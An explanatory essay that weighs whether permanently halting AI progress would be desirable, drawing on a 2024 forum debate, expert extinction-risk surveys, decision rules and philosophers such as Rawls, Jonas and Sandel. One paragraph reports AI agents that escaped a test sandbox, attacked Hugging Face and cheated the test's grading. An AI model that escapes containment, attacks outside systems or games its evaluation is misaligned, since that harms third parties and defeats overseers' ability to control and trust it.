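# Would it be right to stop AI progress for good, if we could? The ethics of a permanent halt and of settling for a good-enough civilization

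## What does it mean to ask whether a permanent halt is desirable?

A permanent halt to AI would end the development of more capable systems for good, though people could keep using the ones they already have. The idea comes up because several companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task, and some of the people building it think it could kill everyone. Others expect it to cure diseases and lengthen lives. The question is whether stopping for good would be better than continuing, assuming humanity could do it.

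Proponents of the good-enough argument for a permanent halt say that human life is already good enough, or could become so without superintelligence, and that it would be wrong to risk it for more. Opponents reply that stopping for good would give up most of what humanity could become and condemn people now alive to die of things that AI might have cured. Some also doubt that a halt would keep anyone safe. Whether a halt is desirable is a separate question from whether any government could bring it about.

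### Desirable is not the same as feasible

Two people can agree that nobody could enforce a permanent halt and still disagree about whether it would be good. The mathematician Haggstrom treats these questions separately in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*. He mainly argues against people who think it undesirable to stop the race to superintelligence. In a footnote, he calls the attitude of those who think it impossible fatalistic and self-fulfilling.

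One of the ways out he lists is that an unforeseen technical obstacle might level off the growth of AI's abilities before any system could overpower humanity. If nobody ever got past the obstacle, AI would stay near its present level permanently, with no need for a treaty or inspectors. Anyone who would welcome this thinks a permanent halt is desirable, whatever they think of the prospects for a treaty.

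A permanent halt to AI progress could be desirable even if no government could enforce one. Philosophers often hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. On that principle, nobody would have a duty to stop AI for good if it couldn't be done, but we could still ask whether a halt would be better than continued progress. Similarly, a doctor who could not have saved a patient can still think the death was bad.

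The ranking also matters in practice because it determines the purpose of a shorter stop. Suppose two governments agree to a ten-year pause, one because it would rather have no superintelligence at all, the other because it wants time for safety research. They will cooperate easily for nine years, but in the tenth the first will look for reasons to extend the pause, while the second will see every further month as a loss.

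What counts as a loss also depends on the answer. If a permanent halt would have been best, then even a safe and generous superintelligence would mean losing a world that humans ran for themselves, and people would have reason to try to keep parts of that world. If a halt would have been a mistake, the loss is the years of delay, and nothing of value is lost when the attempt to halt AI fails.

### What would stop and what would stay

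A pause ends on a planned date or after a set length of time. A conditional ban ends when stated conditions are met, such as proof that the next systems are safe, or the consent of the public. A permanent halt has no end date and no conditions for ending. A rollback goes further and takes away technology that people already use, returning them to an earlier state, such as that of 2010. Today's chatbots would keep working under the first three policies, but a rollback to 2010 would remove them.

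In practice, a conditional ban amounts to a permanent halt if nobody can ever meet its conditions. Haggstrom describes a moratorium that either stays in force indefinitely or ends only with proper guarantees of safety, and he treats the two as one scenario. Even if researchers worked out how to give AI goals that fit human values (the alignment problem), he would want long deliberation before companies went ahead, with respect for democracy and for people's right not to have their lives uprooted without their consent. He also worries about the concentration of power, and about what would give life meaning once AI could do everything.

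A halt in December 2026 would not require anyone to give up what AI can already do. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), companies and consumers began this year to set up AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to compare insurance plans and negotiate contracts with suppliers. AI has also helped scientists design new viruses and answered mathematical questions that had been open for decades. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a collection of manuscripts that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in October on its AI's progress in mathematics.

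A halt also wouldn't remove the hazards of existing systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that outside investigators found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to find out how the test graded them and to cheat it. If progress stopped at this level of ability, these agents would still exist, and people would keep finding new uses for them.

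### The question as a forum post put it in 2024

In January 2024, a writer posting as H.F. put the moral question in an unusually pure form on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good. H.F. asked readers to imagine a world where humans remain the dominant intelligent species on land for more than about 10,000 years. Either nobody develops artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with abilities as broad as a human's), or governments ban or limit it for safety reasons. Narrower AI never gets much beyond its early 2024 level, and AI never has much social or economic impact. Nobody uploads a mind to a computer or uses technology to alter human nature, medicine lengthens life only modestly, and no aliens arrive. Every human being grows up, ages and dies within about 100 years of birth, for as long as the species lasts.

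H.F. asked why we can't just accept that. Most of the effective altruists the author had spoken to thought such a future suboptimal or worse. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is perhaps the best-known advocate of shutting down AI development, would not say that AGI should never exist. The author asked readers to set aside whether anyone could stop AI in practice and stick to the philosophy.

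This stipulated world includes much more than a halt to AI. One commenter pointed out that people could pursue life extension without AGI, though with more difficulty. H.F. agreed that the two are separable in principle but argued that they go together in practice, because human intelligence may not be enough to defeat ageing and societies may not hold together for the centuries the research would take. H.F. also argued that the wish for AGI and the wish for longer life both come from a rejection of natural limits, which H.F. considered dangerous in itself. The first two points are forecasts, but the last is a moral attitude, and someone could reject it while supporting both a permanent halt to AI and research on ageing.

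The stipulation that AI has little economic impact is also out of date. Commenters were already calling it a "2010 world", and H.F. wrote of sticking to humanity's pre-2020 model. AI agents now negotiate contracts, so creating such a world would require rolling AI back as well as halting it. The case for a permanent halt therefore has to defend a world where people live ordinary lives with the AI of 2026 still running in the background.

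The phrase "good enough" came from a commenter who was sure that someone could make an interesting argument for settling for it if that helped to avoid extinction. The same commenter also objected that the present civilization is unstable and will collapse, as the Roman and Chinese empires did, unless technology makes it sustainable. H.F. replied that collapse is not extinction, since humans have recovered from collapses before, and that even certain collapse without AGI would be preferable to an AGI with more than a 5% chance of causing extinction. This is a startling trade, and much of the case for it depends on extinction being worse than anything else that could happen.

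In a note added at the top on 15 January 2024, H.F. wrote that, after discussion, stalling technological progress for good no longer seemed realistic and even a long pause seemed doubtful. H.F. did not retract anything in the note about whether the stalled world would be better.

### What would be bad about extinction

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* uses "extinction risk" only for the biological end of the species, so a disaster that leaves a small surviving population is not extinction. But if ten thousand people survived with no hope of ever rebuilding, that would still be an existential catastrophe. Including lost potential in the definition creates a problem for supporters of a permanent halt, since a civilization that never goes beyond its present level has arguably lost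 much of its potential too.

How bad extinction would be depends on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter because of how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have had a happy life, they wrong nobody and make nobody worse off, because the child never exists. On an impersonal view, the good lives of people who might come to exist also count. It would then be an immense loss if everyone now alive lived a long and contented life but no more children were born, and the last generation's contentment would hardly make up for it.

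Either view can be used to argue for or against a halt. In the forum thread, a commenter made an impersonal argument for continuing, appealing to the enormous populations that advanced technology could make possible. H.F. made an impersonal argument for stopping, which was that AI might prevent vast numbers of future people from existing and being happy. H.F. meant biological people on Earth and did not think digital minds were persons. But elsewhere H.F. said that smaller populations are morally better because fewer beings can suffer. H.F. was unsure whether to prefer an eternal utopia marred by one second of mild headache or nothing at all for ever, but thought the second was the more rational choice. Someone who believes that will find it hard to explain why extinction is uniquely tragic, so a case for a halt that rests on preventing extinction needs a more consistent account of what would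 be lost.

### How likely do experts think it is?

The most often quoted figures come from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its latest survey dates from December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. The group asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median had been 5% a year earlier. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts suspects that it reached too few people at the leading companies.

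Respondents disagreed a great deal, which the medians don't show. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces figures from the December 2024 round in which a quarter of the answers were 1% or below and another quarter were 25% or above. Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 round ranged from 0% to 70%.

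In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) collected newer forecasts of a different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progress by 2030 is rapid, so that machines match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the figure is 2%. That gap is about as close as the forecasts come to estimating how much a halt might reduce the risk. It is a rough guide at best, because AI still advances in the slow scenario, and the forecasters may have imagined the two scenarios differing in other ways too.

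A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is also far less severe than extinction. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* summarises an earlier study in which AI experts gave a 12% chance to an AI catastrophe this century but only 3% to extinction. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 2.1% and 0.38% respectively.

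Some insiders give higher figures, and for shorter periods. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported in September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports both remarks. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania.

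The 10% figure keeps turning up, but for different events over different periods, so the estimates agree less than they seem to. When Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, their median was also 10%, probably because they repeat what humans have written. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be one that people can prove or disprove. Her objection is a good reason not to treat any of these figures as a measurement, but it is no reason to put the risk at zero, which nobody has measured either. The moral question presupposes a real risk of unknown size. Hardly anyone would want to continue AI development if extinction were certain, and the good-enough argument would lose its point if extinction were impossible.

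### Never, later or soon

H.F. would rather nobody ever built AGI, but few people in the public debate go that far, and more of them want superintelligence later. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* opposes only "premature" development, as its title indicates. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who have their own treaty proposal, don't call for a permanent halt either, and Haggstrom leaves open whether humanity should ever proceed. In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, spoke in favor of a slower pace, which is less than a pause. Many working researchers would rather press ahead. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% said that faster global progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and the same share chose slower progress, as Portfolio reports.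 The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most careful case for not waiting too long in a 2026 paper that weighs what people now alive would lose from delay.

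## What is the argument for settling for a good-enough civilization?

The good-enough argument for a permanent halt has five premises:

1. Human life is good enough as it is, or would be with modest improvement.
2. Building superintelligence carries a real risk of human extinction.
3. People should not stake what is good enough for the sake of something better.
4. A civilization that halted AI would keep what it has.
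5. Nothing short of a permanent halt protects it as well.

If all five premises hold, humanity should stop developing more capable AI and never start again. The conclusion depends on every one of them. Someone who finds life today intolerable for most people will reject premise 1, and someone who accepts it may do so only out of attachment to the human condition as they know it. If premise 4 fails, a halt replaces one danger with another. If premise 5 fails, a long pause might work as well as a permanent halt.

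Premise 3, which moves from a danger to a duty to stop, can't be true as a general rule. People drive across town to a better restaurant when they could eat safely at home, and hardly anyone thinks they do wrong. Defenders of the argument have to explain why risking a civilization is different. They can draw on Herbert Simon's and Michael Slote's work on satisficing (choosing what is good enough), John Rawls's account of when to plan for the worst, and Hans Jonas's rule against gambling with humanity's existence.

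### Settling for 100 or trying for 1,000

Suppose settling guarantees humanity a future worth 100, while building superintelligence has a 90% chance of producing a future worth 1,000 and a 10% chance of killing everyone, which counts as 0. The values are made up, and the 10% chance of extinction is only loosely based on the AI Impacts survey.

Someone who maximizes expected value multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Settling comes to 100 and building to 900, so this person builds. They would still build at any chance of extinction below 90%, where the two options are equal. That is an alarming tolerance for risk, and it depends on a successful outcome being ten times better than settling. The economist Charles Jones has modelled how far this tolerance shrinks when extra wealth adds less and less to a good life.

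Someone who follows the maximin rule picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst case is 100 for settling and 0 for building, so this person settles. They would do the same if the chance of extinction were one in a billion, or if the prize were a billion instead of 1,000.

A third person wants the best chance of a future worth at least 100. Settling gives a chance of 1 and building gives a chance of 0.9, so this person settles too. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed a similar rule for investors, which he called "safety first" and which tells them to minimize the chance of falling below some disastrous level. This rule is closest to the good-enough argument because it sets a level that counts as enough, and exceeding that level adds no further value.

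A fourth rule is minimax regret, which people sometimes confuse with maximin, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out. Regret is the gap between the result you got and the best you could have got in the circumstances, and the rule is to make the largest possible regret as small as you can. Settling brings a regret of 900 if superintelligence would have gone well, while building it brings a regret of 100 if it kills everyone. So a person who follows this rule builds, although it ignores probabilities just as maximin does. To reverse the verdict, extinction would have to count as worse than minus 800, which means treating it as very bad in itself and not just as an absence of value.

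Philosophers and economists disagree about which of the two rules counts as precautionary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Sven Ove Hansson replies that precaution means avoiding the worst case, and he defends maximin. A defender of premise 3 therefore can't simply say that we should be careful because we don't know the odds, since two careful people who both ignore the odds can reach opposite conclusions.

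### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for how people choose when they lack the time or knowledge to find the best option. Someone selling a house might set a price she would be happy with and take the first offer that reaches it, which saves her from searching further. But if two such offers arrive on the same morning, satisficing gives her no reason to refuse the higher one, so Simon's idea doesn't support turning down a better world that is already available.

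In the 1980s, the moral philosopher Michael Slote argued that it can be reasonable to decline a better option even when it is available and requires no sacrifice. One of his examples is a person who has had a good lunch and turns down a free snack they would have enjoyed, because they are fine as they are. He thought the same could hold in morality, so that an act could be right if its results were good enough. On this view, a civilization could also be fine as it is. A commenter on H.F.'s forum post recommended Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* for reasons to find a halted world unsatisfying, given the better alternatives. Slote could answer that a good situation doesn't become unsatisfying because a better one is available.

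Settling for good enough is harder to defend when other people would go without something they need. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, argued that several versions of satisficing consequentialism, the moral theory that requires only good-enough outcomes, all permit people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose a safe, free cure for dementia is about to reach a world that is already good enough. An official who only has to keep the world good enough may block the cure. Very few of us would accept that, and the official can't appeal to risk because the cure is safe.

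Some satisficers reply that people may stop short of the best only when going further would require a large sacrifice. Bradley argues that this reply fails too. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, criticizes a later attempt by Richard Yetter Chappell, who limits how much willpower people can be required to use in a situation and requires them to do as much good as they can with the effort they make. A limit on effort is an odd defense of a permanent halt, because stopping every company and government from building better AI would probably take far more effort than letting them continue.

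A better answer is that a halt wouldn't be gratuitous, because in the example superintelligence has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. This answers Bradley well, but it makes the danger the reason for stopping, and a maximizer who thought the danger large enough would also stop. Satisficing also permits a halt without requiring one. In the example, building has an expected value of 900, far above the required 100, so a satisficer who judges options by their expected value may build. Premise 3, however, is that building would be wrong. To prohibit building, the defender has to require people to protect the standard, as the third person in the example does, and that person is a maximizer with an unusual target.

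One can also object that the target is arbitrary. If the line moves from 100 to 101, settling has no chance of reaching it and building has a 0.9 chance, so the argument then favors building. A comfortable landowner in 1800 might have drawn the line at his own way of life, before anesthetics and antibiotics, when around four in ten children died before the age of five. We are glad that progress didn't stop there, and people in 2200 could likewise be glad that it didn't stop at a line we draw today.

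A defender can partly answer this by pointing out that many useful lines are vague, such as the one between childhood and adulthood, and that the vagueness does little harm if the civilization is well above the line. Perhaps the line lies where nearly everyone has food, safety, health care and some freedom to run their own life. But hundreds of millions of people still lack these things, so the argument then depends heavily on the "modest improvement" in premise 1.

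A more precise line would still ignore important differences in value. Under the rule in the example, a world worth 99 counts no more than extinction, and a world worth 1,000 counts no more than one worth 100. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) raise this kind of objection to Nick Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle, which is to maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. They argue that the principle makes sense only if most futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. In their view, people can also change how good the future is by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become permanent. If they are right, counting only the chance of an acceptable future leaves out much that matters, for a halted civilization as much as for any other.

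### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

John von Neumann and Abraham Wald developed maximin in game theory and statistics decades before John Rawls borrowed it for political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. He argued that they would judge the rules by the worst position they might end up in. The economist John Harsanyi replied with the example of a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago, which would require a flight that might crash. Under maximin, the New Yorker would take the dull job. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, notes that Rawls didn't dispute this result. Rawls held that people should use maximin only in special circumstances,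 which don't include this one.

*A core precautionary principle* (Gardiner, 2006) turns those circumstances into a principle for environmental policy. The principle applies maximin when people have little or no reliable information about probabilities, they care relatively little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the feared outcome must be realistic, so that people don't have to guard against every imaginable disaster.

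Extinction is clearly an outcome people can hardly accept, but whether superintelligence could realistically cause it is more contested. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can define something we, by hypothesis, can't yet conceive of. In reply, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares superintelligence to viruses, which were hard to conceive of before modern medicine and later made biological weapons a real threat. The comparison shows that a danger can be real even if it's hard to picture, but it doesn't establish that superintelligence is such a danger. Gardiner himself admitted that he had no principled way to sort realistic outcomes from unrealistic ones.

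The condition about gains is harder to meet. Clarke thinks it rules out most cases where people actually appeal to precaution. His example is genetically modified crops. Opponents argue that the crops won't end hunger or that other methods could, not that they care little about ending it. People who want to stop AI often argue similarly that superintelligence won't cure cancer or that scientists can cure it without superintelligence. Those may be good arguments, but someone who makes them evidently cares about curing cancer. H.F. comes closer to meeting the condition by asking people to accept death within about 100 years of birth, though a parent whose child has an incurable disease would find that hard to agree to.

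Jonathan Aldred, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, reads the condition in a way that doesn't require people to be so indifferent. He takes it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. The parent could then long for a cure and still refuse to risk everyone's life for it. But on this reading, even a minute chance of extinction outweighs any benefit. Almost everyone would let a laboratory study dangerous viruses to make vaccines, even if it might add one part in a billion to the risk. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* raises problems of this general kind for treating precaution as a rule that can override ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Defenders of a halt can avoid the problem by saying that only a substantial chance of extinction counts, but they then have to say how substantial, which requires the probabilities they had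 set aside.

Others doubt that a single rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim that his principle fits our intuitions about the standard cases, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation fit those intuitions better. For example, a cautious captain in fog slows down, posts a lookout and keeps well away from the rocks, but still brings the ship to port.

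### Is the danger uncertain enough?

Clarke explains the condition about probabilities using the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, you know the possible results and their chances, as with a fair die. Under uncertainty, you can list the possibilities but have no sensible way to assign them chances, as with theories of the afterlife. Most real decisions, such as whether an army should attack, mix the two.

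The danger from AI is very uncertain, and researchers in the AI Impacts survey disagreed widely about it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe in a model of rivalry between states and puts typical median forecasts of extinction at around 5%, but notes that there is serious uncertainty about the models in the studies behind these figures. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the precautionary principle of international law to AI and classes the threat to humanity's existence as a risk that scientists still dispute. The threat could therefore, in theory, require precautionary regulation, but requiring such regulation is far from imposing a permanent halt.

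Uncertainty about the exact chance of extinction may also matter less than it seems. If we know only that the chance lies between 1% and 50%, the expected value of building lies between 500 and 990, and even the lowest figure is five times the value of settling. With these payoffs, uncertainty favors settling only if we can't rule out a chance above 90%. Eliezer Yudkowsky does expect extinction with near certainty if anyone builds superintelligence soon, so that possibility is worth taking seriously. But someone who thinks the chance is probably 10% and certainly no more than half can't justify a halt by uncertainty alone.

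Rawls later said that the condition about probabilities plays only a minor role and that his argument rests mainly on the other two. This fits the distinction in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* between two reasons to focus on the worst case. Ambiguity-aversion means deciding as if the odds were unfavorable when we can't estimate them precisely. Risk-avoidance means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when we know their chances exactly. Someone who avoids risk could therefore oppose building AI with a known 10% chance of causing extinction.

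They would have to avoid risk very strongly, though. A common way to model risk-avoidance is to reduce the weight on the better outcome by squaring its probability. The 0.9 chance of success becomes 0.81, and building is still worth 810. Settling comes out ahead only if you raise 0.9 to about the 22nd power. Someone that cautious would turn down a 90% chance of a million dollars for a certain hundred thousand, and most people wouldn't. A defender of settling does better to argue that the better outcome isn't worth ten times as much as what we have.

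The list of dangers may also be too short. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) examines a choice between a well-understood option and one full of "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, a person who counts only the known risks will underestimate the danger of the unfamiliar option. The paper groups all the possibilities nobody has thought of into a "residual state" and weights it by how seriously to take it. People who maximize weighted expected welfare should choose the familiar option if its smallest possible advantage in the residual state, multiplied by that weight, exceeds the other option's weighted advantage in the cases they can list.

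In the example, building leads by 800 on the listed outcomes. Suppose that every surprise is fatal for those who build and harmless for those who settle, the assumption most favorable to a halt, and that the weights on the listed outcomes and the residual state add up to one. Settling then wins only if the residual state gets more than eight ninths of the weight. Combined with the known 10% risk, that again means a 90% chance of extinction from building. The paper gives defenders of a halt a respectable reason to assume a higher risk than the experts do, but with a prize of 1,000 they would have to assume a much higher one.

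Precaution also gives different results depending on whether one judges each AI release separately or all of them together. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes this point in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025), drawing on work by Johanna Thoma. Each slightly more advanced system adds very little to the chance of extinction and may bring real benefits in medicine or public services. A regulator who considers one release at a time will therefore approve it, and may even find that precaution forbids a ban. But a regulator who considers the whole series will see a large risk and a reason to stop, and the precautionary principle doesn't determine which approach is right.

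This is a serious problem for an agency that has to decide about next month's model. It is less serious for premise 3, because the question of whether humanity should stop for good is already about the whole series. But the series has many possible stopping points, and people who think about the worst case don't always choose the first one.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) shows how worst-case reasoning can favor a speed limit over a permanent halt. In their model, society learns about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Developing it is dangerous because nobody can undo it, and waiting has a downside because people are impatient. A regulator who doesn't know how a company learns or what it wants should set a speed limit and adjust it as evidence comes in. Going slowly preserves the chance to halt later if the technology proves too dangerous.

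The result depends on warnings arriving in time. If the first system able to kill everyone looked harmless until it acted, a speed limit would only delay the catastrophe. Koh and Sanguanmoo are not very worried about this. They consider the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught us a good deal. They wrote that in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack was a warning that killed nobody, which supports their view that people learn from building, but it also makes their confidence about the harm look hasty.

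### Jonas's rule against staking humanity

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gives a different argument for premise 3. In his essay *Technology and Responsibility*, he argued that all earlier ethics took for granted that the human condition was fixed, that people could easily tell what was good for them, and that their actions didn't have far-reaching effects. He thought modern technology had ended all this, because people can now change the whole world, including themselves, and can't predict the results.

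In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas argues that nobody may ever gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole", a rule quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. He reaches this rule through a discussion of wagers. Everything we do carries some danger for other people, so a ban on staking their interests at all would make action impossible. But we may not stake everything they have. He allows an exception for a statesman who risks his nation's existence in war to escape something unbearable, but not for one who does so to make a tolerable life magnificent. He thinks people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil, and that most technological progress only improves on what people already have.

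This explains why driving to the restaurant is fine. The diner risks her own life and a little of other people's safety for a better meal, whereas the builders of superintelligence risk everyone, including all future generations, for a better world. Applying Jonas's rule doesn't require probabilities or indifference to the prize. In the example, he would settle even if the prize were a million, because it would still be only an improvement.

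Jonas's rule requires a reason why humanity should exist. If it would be no great loss for humans to die out painlessly, then risking their extinction is bad only because of the harm to people alive at the time. Jonas tried to prove that there ought to be human beings, and the dissertation *On the Outcry of Mute Things* largely examines that attempt. He argued that living things have purposes, that having purposes is good in itself, and that only humans can take responsibility for protecting this good, so there must always be humans to do it. Many philosophers reject the step from what nature is like to what we ought to do. H.F., who cared more about avoiding suffering than about happiness, would have trouble with the conclusion too.

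The word "essence" makes the rule broader than premise 2. A superintelligence that posed no risk of extinction might keep everyone alive and comfortable while taking over every important decision. Jonas could still object to that, but someone who accepts the good-enough argument only because of the danger would have no reason to.

Jonas also advised people to give gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones, which he called a heuristic of fear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports John Harris and Søren Holm's criticism that anyone who systematically discounts the evidence on one side will form distorted beliefs and may do more harm than good. Stephen John replied that scientists seeking the truth and regulators trying to prevent harm can reasonably use different standards of evidence. That seems right for a regulator with one hazard to control. But a government that adopts the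 gloomiest forecast about AI should also adopt the gloomiest forecast about a world without it, so it can't use the heuristic to decide whether to stop AI.

### When both paths can end in extinction

Critics of precaution have made this argument for decades, and Clarke describes two forms of it. Neil Manson argues that any measure against a danger carries dangers of its own. For example, deep cuts in carbon emissions might cause an economic depression, and then a dictatorship. Cass Sunstein adds that precaution can deprive people of benefits that would have saved their lives, as when regulators hold back a drug that works. Anyone who forbids every action that might end in disaster therefore has to forbid both acting and not acting. Clarke grants that Gardiner's rule escapes this paradox, because someone who uses maximin compares the worst cases of all the options instead of considering only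 one.

The comparison has to include the worst case of a halt. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejects the analogy between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play is safe, but humanity without superintelligence would still face its current threats, and new technologies other than AI could add to them. Superintelligence might remove those threats. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the reasoning of various speakers into steps, and five of them make a similar argument. They say advanced AI could deal with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change, and so is more likely to save humanity from destroying itself than to destroy humanity.

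Suppose instead that the settled world has a 0.7 chance of staying at 100, and that otherwise humanity dies out from some other cause. Building still has a 0.9 chance of 1,000.

| Rule | Settled world certain to stay at 100 | Settled world stays at 100 with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | Build (900 against 100) | Build (900 against 70) |
| Best worst case (maximin) | Settle (100 against 0) | Tie (0 against 0) |
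| Smallest possible regret | Build (100 against 900) | Build (100 against 1,000) |
| Best chance of at least 100 | Settle (1 against 0.9) | Build (0.9 against 0.7) |

The person who wanted the best chance of a good-enough future now chooses to build. They still give no credit for anything above 100, but building has become the safer way to keep what is good enough. They would settle only if a halted civilization's chance of lasting were above 0.9, however large or small the prize from building. So a defender of a halt who relies on this rule has to show that a halted civilization is more likely to last than superintelligence is to go well. This is premise 4, and supporting it requires evidence about wars, diseases and governments.

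Maximin ends in a tie only because the settled world's worst case is extinction. If its worst case is instead a collapse that some people survive, that is still better than extinction, so maximin favors settling. H.F. relied on this difference between collapse and extinction. But the worst case of a halt could also be a permanent dictatorship that enforces it. Some people would think that better than extinction and others worse, and Clarke notes that there may be no rational way to compare such outcomes. Maximin can't guide people who disagree about which of these outcomes is worse.

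Jonas's ban on gambling for improvement might likewise not apply, because he allowed a statesman to stake everything to escape the greatest evil. If a halted civilization were likely to die out within a few generations, building superintelligence would be an attempt to save it.

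## Is attachment to human life as it is a reason or a bias?

If a company proved that its superintelligence would kill no one and would do what people asked, arguments for a halt based on danger would no longer apply. Many people, probably including H.F., would still hesitate to switch it on. H.F. told a commenter that being human means being biological, mortal and earthbound, so turning people into digital minds would destroy humanity, even if one could also call it a kind of evolution. H.F. thought that even Yudkowsky's objections to AI were only instrumental, because they concern the harm AI might do.

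Attachment to human life as it is could be a mere preference for the familiar or a sound response to the value of what already exists. If it is a good reason, it supports a halt even if AI were proven safe.

### Relinquishment, enough and the gift of life

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early call to stop. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He proposed "relinquishment", or limiting dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. According to a news report on the site of IATP, an agriculture and trade policy institute, he cited the American government's decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. A co-founder of the transhumanist magazine *Extropy* replied in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*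 that Joy was doing what theocrats and autocrats had done for centuries. Joy's argument is mainly about danger, so proof that the technologies were safe would answer most of it.

The environmentalist Bill McKibben goes further in his book *Enough* (2003). He argues that people have reached a point where further technology would take away more than it gave, which Publishers Weekly's review describes as a moral and spiritual boundary. Bailey, in a hostile review called *Enough already*, quotes McKibben's complaint that these are "anti-choice technologies", which would take freedom first from parents and then from every later generation. Parents would lose it because, once some families engineered their children, others would have to follow or see their own fall behind. The evangelical writer Russell Moore expected to disagree with McKibben about almost everything, but in *Enough Is Not Enough*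 (2007) he reports often saying "Amen" while reading the book.

The same pressure acts on a company that would rather not use AI, which is why people might need a collective halt to get a world that each of them prefers. But competition can also have good results. Farmers once had to buy tractors or go out of business, and few of their grandchildren wish that everyone had kept ploughing with horses.

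Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, objects to the attitude behind such technologies. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he argues that we should regard our talents and our children as gifts, which we didn't earn and shouldn't try to control completely. He thinks parents who choose a child's traits lose an "openness to the unbidden". McPherson's *Existential Conservatism* defends a similar appreciation of the world as we find it.

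Sandel accepts medicine because it restores health instead of perfecting people. He could accept a superintelligence that cured dementia and still reject one that designed babies. His position therefore supports laws about what people may do with AI. It supports stopping AI altogether only if the whole project is an attempt at mastery, and anyone who thinks it is has to explain why vaccination wasn't one too.

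In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that experiences that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. A being with a mind far beyond ours might have a splendid life by its own standards and be bored by the friendships, books and sports that make our lives good. Agar accepts modest enhancement of human abilities but rejects radical enhancement. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* explains that he is less interested in whether an enhanced person would be the same individual than in "what makes our continued existence meaningful or valuable".

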